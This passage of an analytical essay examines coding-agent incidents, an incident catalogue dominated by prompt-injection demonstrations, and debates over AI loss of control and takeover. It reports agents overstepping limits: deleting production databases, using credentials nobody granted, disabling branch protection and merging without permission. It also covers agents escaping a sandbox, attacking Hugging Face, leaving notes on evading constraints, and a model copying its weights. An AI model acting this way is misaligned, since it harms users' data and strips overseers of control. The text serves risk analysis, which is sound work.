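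Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 cases, more than any other category. Tests run by AI developers come next with 30, including some in which agents broke into outside systems.

Each incident has one main cause. "Wrong target" means the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount, as in the DataTalks.Club incident. "Unchecked step" means the agent did roughly what the user wanted but took a high-impact step that would normally need someone's confirmation or a tighter limit. For example, some coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. "Left its scope" means the agent went outside its task, for example by escaping a sandbox.

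| Main cause | All incidents (199) | Coding agents (67) | Real-world harm, all agents (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 82 | 27 | 2 |
| Unchecked step | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| Left its scope | 27 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 21 | 23 |
| Disregarded an instruction | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 30 | 6 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the largest cause in the first two columns but is almost absent from the last. This is because 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Only 72 incidents caused real-world harm, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each.

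Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 72 involved coding agents, but limits can be worked out from their table. All but two of the 25 wrong-target incidents caused real harm, so at least 19 of the 21 involving coding agents did. At most two of the 27 prompt injections involving coding agents caused real harm. In the public record, coding agents have therefore caused harm far more often by acting on the wrong target than by obeying an attacker.

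Coding agents rarely disregard instructions, with six documented cases. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction because the instruction is no longer in its prompt. One user had told an assistant built on the OpenClaw agent only to suggest emails for deletion. The assistant then shortened its context, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails, which would have looked like defiance to the user.

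The causes are less certain than they appear in the table. Two AI models assigned them from summaries of the reports, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same cause for only 55, though it agreed on whether there was an attacker for 66. The ranking of wrong targets above unchecked steps could therefore easily change, but the finding that most real harm involved no attacker is fairly secure. Each incident was also assigned only one cause, even though some had several. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token meant for another job, misjudged what it was deleting and was not asked to confirm the deletion.

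A bigger problem is that the catalogue contains only incidents that people chose to make public. Security researchers publish attacks because finding them is their job, so prompt injection is overrepresented among the 199 incidents. Victims are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than about a deletion they quickly undid. Companies often have good reason to keep quiet, and Amazon gave its account of the Kiro outage in response to a newspaper that already had the story.

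Some kinds of harm are also easier to notice than others. An owner finds out about a deleted database almost immediately, but may never learn that an agent sent a password to a stranger. Data loss may therefore make up a smaller share of actual harm than of the catalogue, and attackers may be behind a larger share than the 10 in 72 cases recorded there.

Catalogues that rely on news stories can also repeat mistakes from early reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of incidents in the news. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss without mentioning the recovery, and OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Grigorev's data as lost although he got it back. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem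 by checking incidents against first-hand sources, and only 29 of their 199 incidents rest on news alone. They rejected a story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, an incident the broadcaster's investigation blamed on human error.

The catalogue can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions the reports are drawn from. With millions of people using coding agents every week, 67 incidents in 22 months could mean that serious failures are very rare, or that very few become public.

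## The view that these are ordinary operations failures

Many people who run software for a living see the incidents above as failures of operations, the work of keeping live systems going. They point out that engineers with the same access made the same mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database, long before coding agents existed. They add that the remedies are well known and that the losses were limited.

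If this view is right, the incidents are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. An accident supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. An agent that can reach a production database with a carelessly issued token will probably delete something eventually, whether or not more advanced AI systems are dangerous.

### GitLab's deletion in 2017

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, ran a deletion command on the wrong database server. According to GitLab's first incident report (2017), he noticed after a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left. InfoQ (2017) reported that the site came back about 18 hours later.

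GitLab never recovered the changes that users made to the database between 17:20 and midnight. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The loss could have been larger, because GitLab took automatic snapshots only once a day, but the same engineer had happened to take one by hand for other work about six hours before the outage.

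Much of the GitLab incident resembles the agent cases. One command went to the wrong target and did its damage within seconds, and the company's routine backups left a large gap. GitLab's permanent loss was probably larger than that of PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, which both recovered their databases. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought that anyone who administers systems for long enough will eventually "execute a destructive command on the wrong machine."

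The comparison shows that people can make this mistake, but not that they make it as often as agents do. Comparing the rates would require a count of destructive errors per thousand hours of work, or per thousand commands, for people and agents with similar access, and nobody seems to have published one. The GitLab incident is also more like Grigorev's case than the PocketOS one. GitLab's engineer was working on the database servers, much as Grigorev's agent was working on his cloud infrastructure, whereas the PocketOS agent had a task in staging and no reason to touch production.

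### Who holds the view

Amazon stated this view most bluntly in its rebuttal about the Kiro outage, which it blamed on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon has an obvious interest in that explanation, and the security blog flyingpenguin called it blame displacement in *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*.

People with less at stake give similar explanations. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, attributes the damage at PocketOS to "human design choices" such as excessive access and fragile backups. Even Crane, who published the agent's confession, blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware.

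People who explain these outages as ordinary operations failures mostly don't discuss catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the connection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people can decide how much power an AI system gets. They therefore rely mainly on safeguards outside the model, such as least privilege, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions. They think the companies that build and deploy AI should be responsible for preventing accidents, and they expect market pressure to be enough in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps.

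Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They accept that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could accidentally destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they see that concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident.

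In March 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues applied similar thinking to agents in a letter to the US standards agency NIST, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Princeton CITP). They list deleted production databases among the harms of unreliable agents, and argue that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". They draw on tests of 14 models, in which the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, score the consistency of the outcomes at 30% to 75%.

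The letter also makes the failures look less ordinary. A faulty script usually fails the same way each time, so a test can catch it, but an agent can pass a test five times and then do something different in production. The Princeton researchers think existing cybersecurity frameworks don't fully cover this kind of failure, and they recommend borrowing methods from aviation and nuclear power. They describe the possible severity of agents' errors as "unbounded".

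They also treat coding assistants as fairly safe because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. That is true of a tool that suggests code, but an agent in auto mode runs shell commands without waiting for a person to review them. For high-stakes work without human review, they ask for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and in March they judged that no agent came close.

### The remedies and the fintech study

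The usual remedies limit what an agent can do, regardless of its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states the rule as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where blast radius means everything that one mistake can damage before someone has to authorise a further step. Jarmak recommends that an agent normally have read-only access. When it needs to change something, it should get temporary permission for one kind of action on one target. No credential the agent can reach should be able to delete backups. Engineers should then check that the system refuses forbidden actions and still allows the permitted one.

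Companies have made changes of this kind after accidents. Replit separated its databases, and Fortune (2025) reported that it also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Jarmak found no controlled comparison of these practices, and the evidence for them is mostly incident reports. The case for them is based on how they work. For example, a database set to block a deletion will block it whether the request comes from a person, a script or an agent.

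The most detailed evidence on how agents interact with older controls comes from Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Its technical lead ran many Claude Code sessions at once through his own GitHub account, which had administrator rights. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests merged at the company between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions.

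The company wanted every change to pass a test and be approved by someone other than its author before it was merged. Before 3 October, administrators could bypass this rule, and only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. GitHub then enforced the rule on everyone, and all 263 merges into the main branch from that date met both. These counts exclude automatic updates by a bot. For 71 of the 263, the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. GitHub recorded these as the lead's own approvals, and he kept no record of which ones he had decided himself.

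Manji found other lapses from the period before enforcement settled. Agents switched off branch protection to let individual merges through, in some cases under a recorded emergency change. One agent merged two pull requests although it had been told only to research and report. A script recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they hadn't. He concludes that "Agents did not create new kinds of control failure", because shared logins, unenforced written rules and scripts that read the wrong status all existed before agents. In his view, agents changed how often these weaknesses caused problems.

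Manji's study supports the operations view fairly well, because written instructions did little to stop the agents, while the enforced rule held wherever it applied. But the study covers one company with three engineers, and Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. He also had no comparable period without agents, so "more often" is his judgement, not a measurement. The frequency matters because a company might tolerate a weakness that an engineer exploits twice a year but not one that agents exploit every day.

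The case of the deleted scratch tables gives the view some further support. Salomon and colleagues describe a review that found both deletions were authorised, and the company didn't treat them as security incidents. So a log entry showing that an agent deleted a production table may record only normal work. The researchers also say they aren't proposing a new root cause of risk. For that team, they recommend read-only production access by default, temporary access when a task requires it, and separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a production database. A database administrator who had never used an agent would be familiar with all of these measures.

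The losses have also mostly been limited. Jarmak cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which 90.5% of misalignment episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust but did no irreversible harm. The researchers could count only problems that showed up in the sessions.

### Agents that look for credentials

Gizmodo accepted Amazon's point that a person could have made Kiro's mistake, but replied that no person had. This is a weak objection, because one accident can't show whether agents make the mistake more often than people do.

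The better objection is that the PocketOS agent worked around a failed credential before the deletion. It "went looking for a fix on its own", according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), and used a token that nobody had given it for the task. A script with a wrong password stops and prints an error, and an engineer can read the script and list everything it might do. For an agent that tries to get around each refusal, that list has to include anything it could do with any credential it might find.

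Defenders of the operations view can reply that access control stops both. If the token had only been able to manage web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database, whatever it was trying to do. Jarmak argues that even when an agent misunderstands its task or follows an attacker's instructions, its requests still come from an account with limited rights. People in a hurry also borrow credentials that aren't meant for them, so the behaviour is more like an impatient colleague's than something entirely new.

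I think the reply is right about how to prevent such accidents, but following it takes more care than it seems to. An agent that can't delete a backup directly might find a stored administrator token, edit the policy that limits it, or ask another service to do the job. Jarmak warns that all of these routes need checking. A forgotten token could sit harmlessly in a folder for years because nobody had a reason to look for it, but an agent may look for it within minutes of its first error. Some platforms offer only broad permissions. For those, she suggests putting a narrower service in front of the platform or keeping a person in charge of destructive actions.

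The reply also depends on the controls holding. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares this with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The comparison is fair with regard to the lack of preparation. But Hugging Face hadn't given those agents any access, so it is much harder to blame the attack on a token that carelessly allowed too much.

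The phrase "normal accident" doesn't much support the operations view either. It comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management, and that society might have to redesign or abandon some of those systems. If coding agents are systems of this kind, the known remedies will make accidents rarer but won't end them.

### What the view predicts

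After almost any accident, someone can name a permission whose removal would have prevented it. The operations view can therefore explain almost any failure in hindsight, so testing it requires predictions made beforehand.

If this view is right, failures should depend more on access than on the model. If researchers gave the same model broad credentials in one copy of a company's systems and narrow ones in another, serious losses should mostly occur in the first. Changing the model but keeping the broad credentials should make less difference. Agents should also usually stop or ask when a properly enforced control blocks them. If they regularly found ways around such controls, that would be strong evidence against the view. The protection changes at Bashi AI don't settle this, because the agents were using an account that had permission to make them.

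If this view is right, people and agents with the same access should also make similar errors at roughly similar rates. Acting on the wrong target is a common error in the incident records of both, but the rates are unknown.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a riskier prediction, that an AI system will have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. The record so far counts against this, at least for small companies. Many Claude Code users were bypassing permission checks, and Techzine noted that the tools PocketOS used were standard in software development. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a car-rental database isn't consequential in the sense they meant. Their prediction would then have to be tested at banks, hospitals and power companies.

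Replit, Amazon and Railway all tightened their controls after something went wrong. Learning from accidents this way works as long as the first one is small enough to recover from.

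## The view that the means for a catastrophe are already in place

An AI system that could do enormous harm before anyone stopped it would leave no small first accident to learn from. Sceptics used to have a simple answer to this worry, which was that nobody would give such a system the access it needed. Some writers on AI risk think events have overtaken that answer, and coding agents are the clearest example. What matters for this view is the access that made the database deletions possible, more than the deletions themselves. Few writers set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts fit together like this:

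1. To cause a catastrophe through loss of control, an AI system would need to act on other computers, persist when people try to stop it, obtain resources and communicate.
2. One reason to doubt that this could happen was that nobody would grant an AI system such access.
3. Developers now grant it to coding agents routinely.
4. So lack of access no longer prevents a catastrophe. The remaining barriers are the system's limited skill, its aims, and people's ability to detect what it is doing.

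The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Someone can accept the whole argument and still think loss of control very unlikely, because any one of the remaining barriers might be enough to prevent it.

### The debate about keeping an AI in a box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, published a dialogue about confining an AI to sealed hardware, where it could communicate only by text with its programmers. One speaker thinks this would contain the AI until people were sure it was safe. The other replies that it might contain an AI less intelligent than people, but that a far more intelligent one would persuade someone to let it out.

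Yudkowsky tested the claim as a game. He played the AI and talked by text for at least two hours with a volunteer, who only had to keep refusing to let the AI out. His rules barred him from offering real money or tricking the volunteer into typing the wrong words. He won both games he played that year, and a wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, records that he lost two of three later ones. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal. Five games between humans are little evidence about AI, but they suggest that people are easier to persuade than they expect.

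*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier review that found a general consensus that confining a very capable AI system, or "boxing" it, would eventually fail. It also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people, though the proof doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) is more hopeful about boxing systems of limited ability. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly boxed AI that only answers questions still affects the world through its answers, since a skilled enough system might use them to persuade its controllers to give it more control.

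Sceptics expected people to be more careful with AI than they have been with coding agents. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He thought disaster scenarios were self-refuting because they assumed people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

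Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used to reply that an AI cut off from the world is safe but useless, since people build AI for its effects on the world. They now say the question is moot, because AI companies already connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can.

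The spread of coding agents counts against this expectation of caution, as it does against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But Pinker also argued that an AI would need control of the factories that make its processors, the infrastructure that powers them and the robots that act for it, and a token for a cloud account gives it control of none of these.

When a vendor puts a new model behind a coding agent, the agent's tokens and its user's permission settings normally stay as they were, so nothing in the setup forces developers to reconsider them. A sceptic could say that developers are relaxed about today's agents because these agents aren't very dangerous, and perhaps they would choose to be stricter with a more powerful one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, makes a related point about people who work on AI safety and let their own agents run unrestricted.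 The writer doesn't think running Claude Code is catastrophic, but expects later models to be more dangerous and wants users to know in advance where they would draw the line.

### Where access fits in Carlsmith's argument

The best-known attempt to set out the whole case for catastrophe step by step is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He argues that the following could all come true by 2070:

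1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
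4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and reached about 5% overall. A year later he raised this to more than 10%.

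Access comes up in Carlsmith's discussions of the incentives to deploy AI and of how to control an AI whose goals aren't quite right, though none of his six steps is about access itself. He compares such an AI to Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Hiring Bob is fine because the employer pays him for the work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account. Developers who start a coding agent under their own account skip that precaution. Carlsmith adds that a Bob who was better at hacking might get into the bank account anyway.

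The spread of coding agents should mainly change the risk estimates of people who had doubted that AI systems would be given this kind of access. Suppose someone gave the step about incentives to deploy a probability of 80% and reached 5% overall. If coding agents proved that step beyond doubt, the total would rise to only 6.25%. A sceptic who agreed about every other step but gave this one 10% would have started at about 0.6%, and the same proof would raise their total tenfold. Coding agents don't fully prove the step, however, because people might withdraw access from a system that plainly sought power.

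The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives access more prominence. It names three factors that would all have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. It divides the environment into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do). A coding agent with a cloud login often has plenty of access and permissions. Criticality varies far more, and PocketOS's booking records are much less critical than a power grid.

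### Who draws the conclusion from coding agents

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to the full argument. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or a malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state eventually, because firms will have growing reasons to give better systems wider access. But this state requires capabilities as well as access, and they write about AI systems in general. On their severity scale, the database deletions would count as "deviation", the lowest of three levels.

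*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) takes this view furthest among that year's works on coding agents. It compares coding agents with OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant to which people give their email passwords and card numbers. The paper concludes that a coding agent on a laptop has the same potential for unintended actions because it inherits its user's access. It warns that an agent could behave like a virus or a backdoor because of a mistake, a bad goal, an untrustworthy vendor or prompt injection.

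Most security researchers do not discuss catastrophe. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes a 1975 statement of least privilege by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, but it is about ordinary attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, does write about loss of control. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models as Level 2 on the institute's risk scale, but those incidents happened during tests by AI developers and government, not in a customer's repository.

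### The preconditions one by one

A typical agent on a developer's machine has some of the preconditions in full and others only in a weak form, but the argument treats access as a single thing that agents either have or lack.

| Precondition | Typical local agent | Only some agents | None by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A shell under its user's account | A shell with no sandbox or approvals | Control of machines its user can't reach |
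| Persistence | Files and notes that later sessions read | Scheduled runs with nobody present | A copy of its own model |
| Credentials | Logins and keys left on the machine | Tokens for a whole production account | Administrator rights at many organisations |
| Messages to other agents | Shared files and code comments | Chat apps and agent-to-agent protocols | A private channel to other users' sessions |
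| Money and computing power | Its user's own machine | A cloud account that bills the owner, or a payment card | Funds of its own |

The ability to run code is the easiest precondition to establish, though sandboxes limit it. After investigating reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI said this happened most often when users had turned on full access and run Codex without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the most dangerous form of access is often one that users choose. Alpert (2025), a programmer, expected most coding agents to move into cloud environments, and companies to give them credentials with fewer permissions than their users have. If that happens widely, the claim that developers routinely grant broad access will become less true.

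**Persistence.** An agent can easily leave files behind, but a model is still needed to read them and choose further commands. That model usually runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can cut it off. To survive that, a system would need a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and hardware to run them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. An ordinary coding agent has no access to its weights unless it runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

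An agent's access tends to accumulate during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that can still open a file after the step that required it is over. The paper proposes a program called Portico, which grants access for a step and revokes it afterwards. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a sandbox may protect the local machine without preventing misuse of a remote service that the agent logs in to legitimately.

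Any two agents that work on the same repository can leave text for each other, and some have more direct channels. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw connects to chat services such as Discord, Signal and WhatsApp. Google has published a protocol for communication between agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave agents shells, files and browsers for three weeks in February 2026. They classed eight of their sixteen case studies as harmful, and one outcome was a partial takeover of a system.

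Developers are more careful with money than with servers. The programmer Steve Yegge, quoted by Willison (2025), hadn't yet given an agent access to his bank account, but he had given one access to his live Google Cloud systems, where it wiped a database password and locked him out of his network. Withholding a bank account protects less than it seems to, because an agent with the right cloud permissions can rent more servers and the bill goes to the account's owner.

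According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud account, a key step in copying themselves to new hardware. An agent that uses a developer's cloud login avoids those checks because the developer has already passed them. Spending limits and billing alerts would still restrict what it could rent and for how long.

### Why access may not be enough

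Even complete access wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, holds that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a tendency to use them to take control, and it distinguishes loss of control from single unauthorised acts. Carlsmith thinks that an AI system that sought power would find it hard to get and keep. It would face monitoring, security teams and perhaps other AI systems, and some of what it needed, such as a chip factory, costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

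In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the necessary skill. It said agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement already looked dated five months later, after the attack on Hugging Face. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* reports that other runs continued to attack OpenAI's computers and obtained administrator access to an internal research cluster.

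This incident also complicates the argument from access, because nobody had given those agents access to the systems they reached. According to an account by VUB, a university in Brussels, they got into servers with credentials that someone had left publicly exposed. Access and skill can partly replace each other, as in Carlsmith's example of Bob, so an agent with a powerful token needs little skill to do harm, and a very skilled agent may not need a token from its user. The remaining barriers therefore aren't independent of the one that has fallen, and restricting tokens will protect less as models get better at finding or stealing them.

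The incident provides less evidence about the agents' aims, which have to be established separately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the policy researcher Samuel Hammond distinguishes between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The VUB account also finds no malicious intent and describes the agents as improving their test scores under a badly designed system for scoring and detecting what they did.

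Detection worked poorly in the Hugging Face incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* cites a Reuters report that the AI was loose for almost a week before anyone caught it. Reuters' sources also said that one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Such notes are a crude form of persistence and communication. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how mild the incident was. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that the first instance of a danger is often weak, just as the first symptom of a cancer may be a mild cough. His reply is reasonable if the danger grows as models improve, but we can't tell from this incident alone how much worse a later one would be.

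A catastrophe may require less than the argument's list of preconditions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it. A system that only causes disruption doesn't need money or a copy of its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people could also give up control deliberately, by releasing highly autonomous systems.

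### Divided access and the AI companies

The best objection to the argument is that no agent holds all this access at once. Each session has the credentials of one user at one organisation, and most of those credentials open a website, a test server or a small firm's records. Even a million credentials like these don't add up to the rare kind of access that could do catastrophic harm, and saying that agents "have cloud access" confuses the two.

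Defenders reply that a few models run most of these sessions, so access may be less scattered than it looks, especially if the sessions fail together. Carlsmith lists coordination between copies of a model as a possible advantage over human groups. But two sessions of the same model don't normally share a memory or know of each other, so they would have to find a way to communicate, or else act alike without communicating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence so far of correlated failures between agents in deployed systems.

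People can combine the access held by agents at different organisations more easily than the agents can. Krebs on Security describes an attack on a coding assistant that put rogue agents on thousands of systems. The attackers only had to compromise a tool that many developers had already installed, and the attack did not depend on the AI having aims of its own. Dividing access among organisations is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, though thousands of developers' machines are not critical infrastructure.

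The case for catastrophic risk is stronger for agents inside AI companies, where several preconditions that ordinary coding agents lack are all in one place. The companies' clusters hold large amounts of computing power, the weights of unreleased models, the code that trains the next ones and sometimes the systems that monitor the agents. An agent with administrator rights there could in principle copy its own weights or turn off the monitoring. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military.

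The companies also have strong reasons to widen this access. In *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports on a workshop which found that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, though participants disagreed about how fast research would accelerate. He writes that the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Fewer people would then be watching what the agents do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI left its model running for days without human monitoring and with many of its safeguards off. According to One Useful Thing, the company stopped the tests only after the agents had gained administrator access to the research cluster and set off a security alert.

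## The view that a catastrophe could come by accident

If the argument from access is right, an AI system's aims are one of the last barriers to a catastrophe. On a third view, good aims protect less than they seem to, because a system could do enormous damage while trying to do what its user asked. It would only need wide access, the skill to take drastic actions, and a tendency to sometimes choose the wrong action.

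Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come close to this view. They expect advanced AI to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and they think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They don't claim that such accidents would be catastrophic in scale, so anyone who holds the full view has to add that claim.

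People who see a deleted database as an operations failure treat it as a routine fault with a known fix. People who worry about access think it mainly shows what agents can reach, and that the real danger would come from a more skilled system with bad aims. People who hold the accident view consider the deletion a small instance of the danger, and think the same kind of mistake by an agent running a power grid would be a large one. Their argument holds only if small accidents are evidence about large ones, which is a separate question.

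There is good evidence that agents can be both capable and unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that accuracy had risen over 24 months of releases while reliability had barely improved. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

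### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele and colleagues ask whether an AI's mistakes are consistent or erratic. They run the same model on the same task many times and compare the results with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result. Variance measures how much the individual runs differ from that average. The two add up to the total error, and the researchers define incoherence as variance's share of it:

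error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value near 1 means its mistakes differ from run to run.

For coding tasks, the researchers check each run against unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). If an agent fails a given test in a fraction p of its runs, then bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), which sum to p. Averaging these over the tests gives the task's bias² and variance.

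Suppose two agents work on a task with ten tests, and each fails 10% of the tests overall. Agent A fails the same test in every run and always passes the other nine. Agent B fails each of the ten tests in a tenth of its runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

An engineer would find agent A's mistake on the first run and could plan around it, but agent B might pass every test one day and break something different the next.

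Under this formula, incoherence on a single test is 1 − p, where p is the failure rate, so it rises as failures get rarer. If an agent improves from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If an agent wiped a database in one run out of 1,000, its incoherence on that outcome would be 0.999. Almost any rare accident therefore counts as incoherent, whatever caused it.

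Separating bias from variance also requires putting the same agent in the same situation many times. Hägele and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as a failure that seems random, but nobody can tell from one deletion whether it came from bias or variance.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. These 2025 models are older than the ones behind the 2026 mishaps. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real GitHub code (SWE-bench), and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. For multiple choice, they used a version of the same split that compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

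The researchers' firmest finding is that errors become more incoherent the longer a model reasons or acts. This held for every model and kind of task they measured. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so to check whether difficulty explained the result, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. The SWE-bench runs showed the same pattern when split by number of actions.

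That check rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. The finding still matters for coding agents, which can take very long chains of actions.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent or more so, although that trend was noisy.

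In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of up to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

The paper also reports an older survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who first proposed the "hot mess" theory. Some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. These rankings are the judgments of 11 people, so they are better evidence of how people think of intelligence than of how AI systems fail.

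Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This is little help to an agent working on a live database, because its first attempt may be irreversible.

### Criticism of the measure, and the replies

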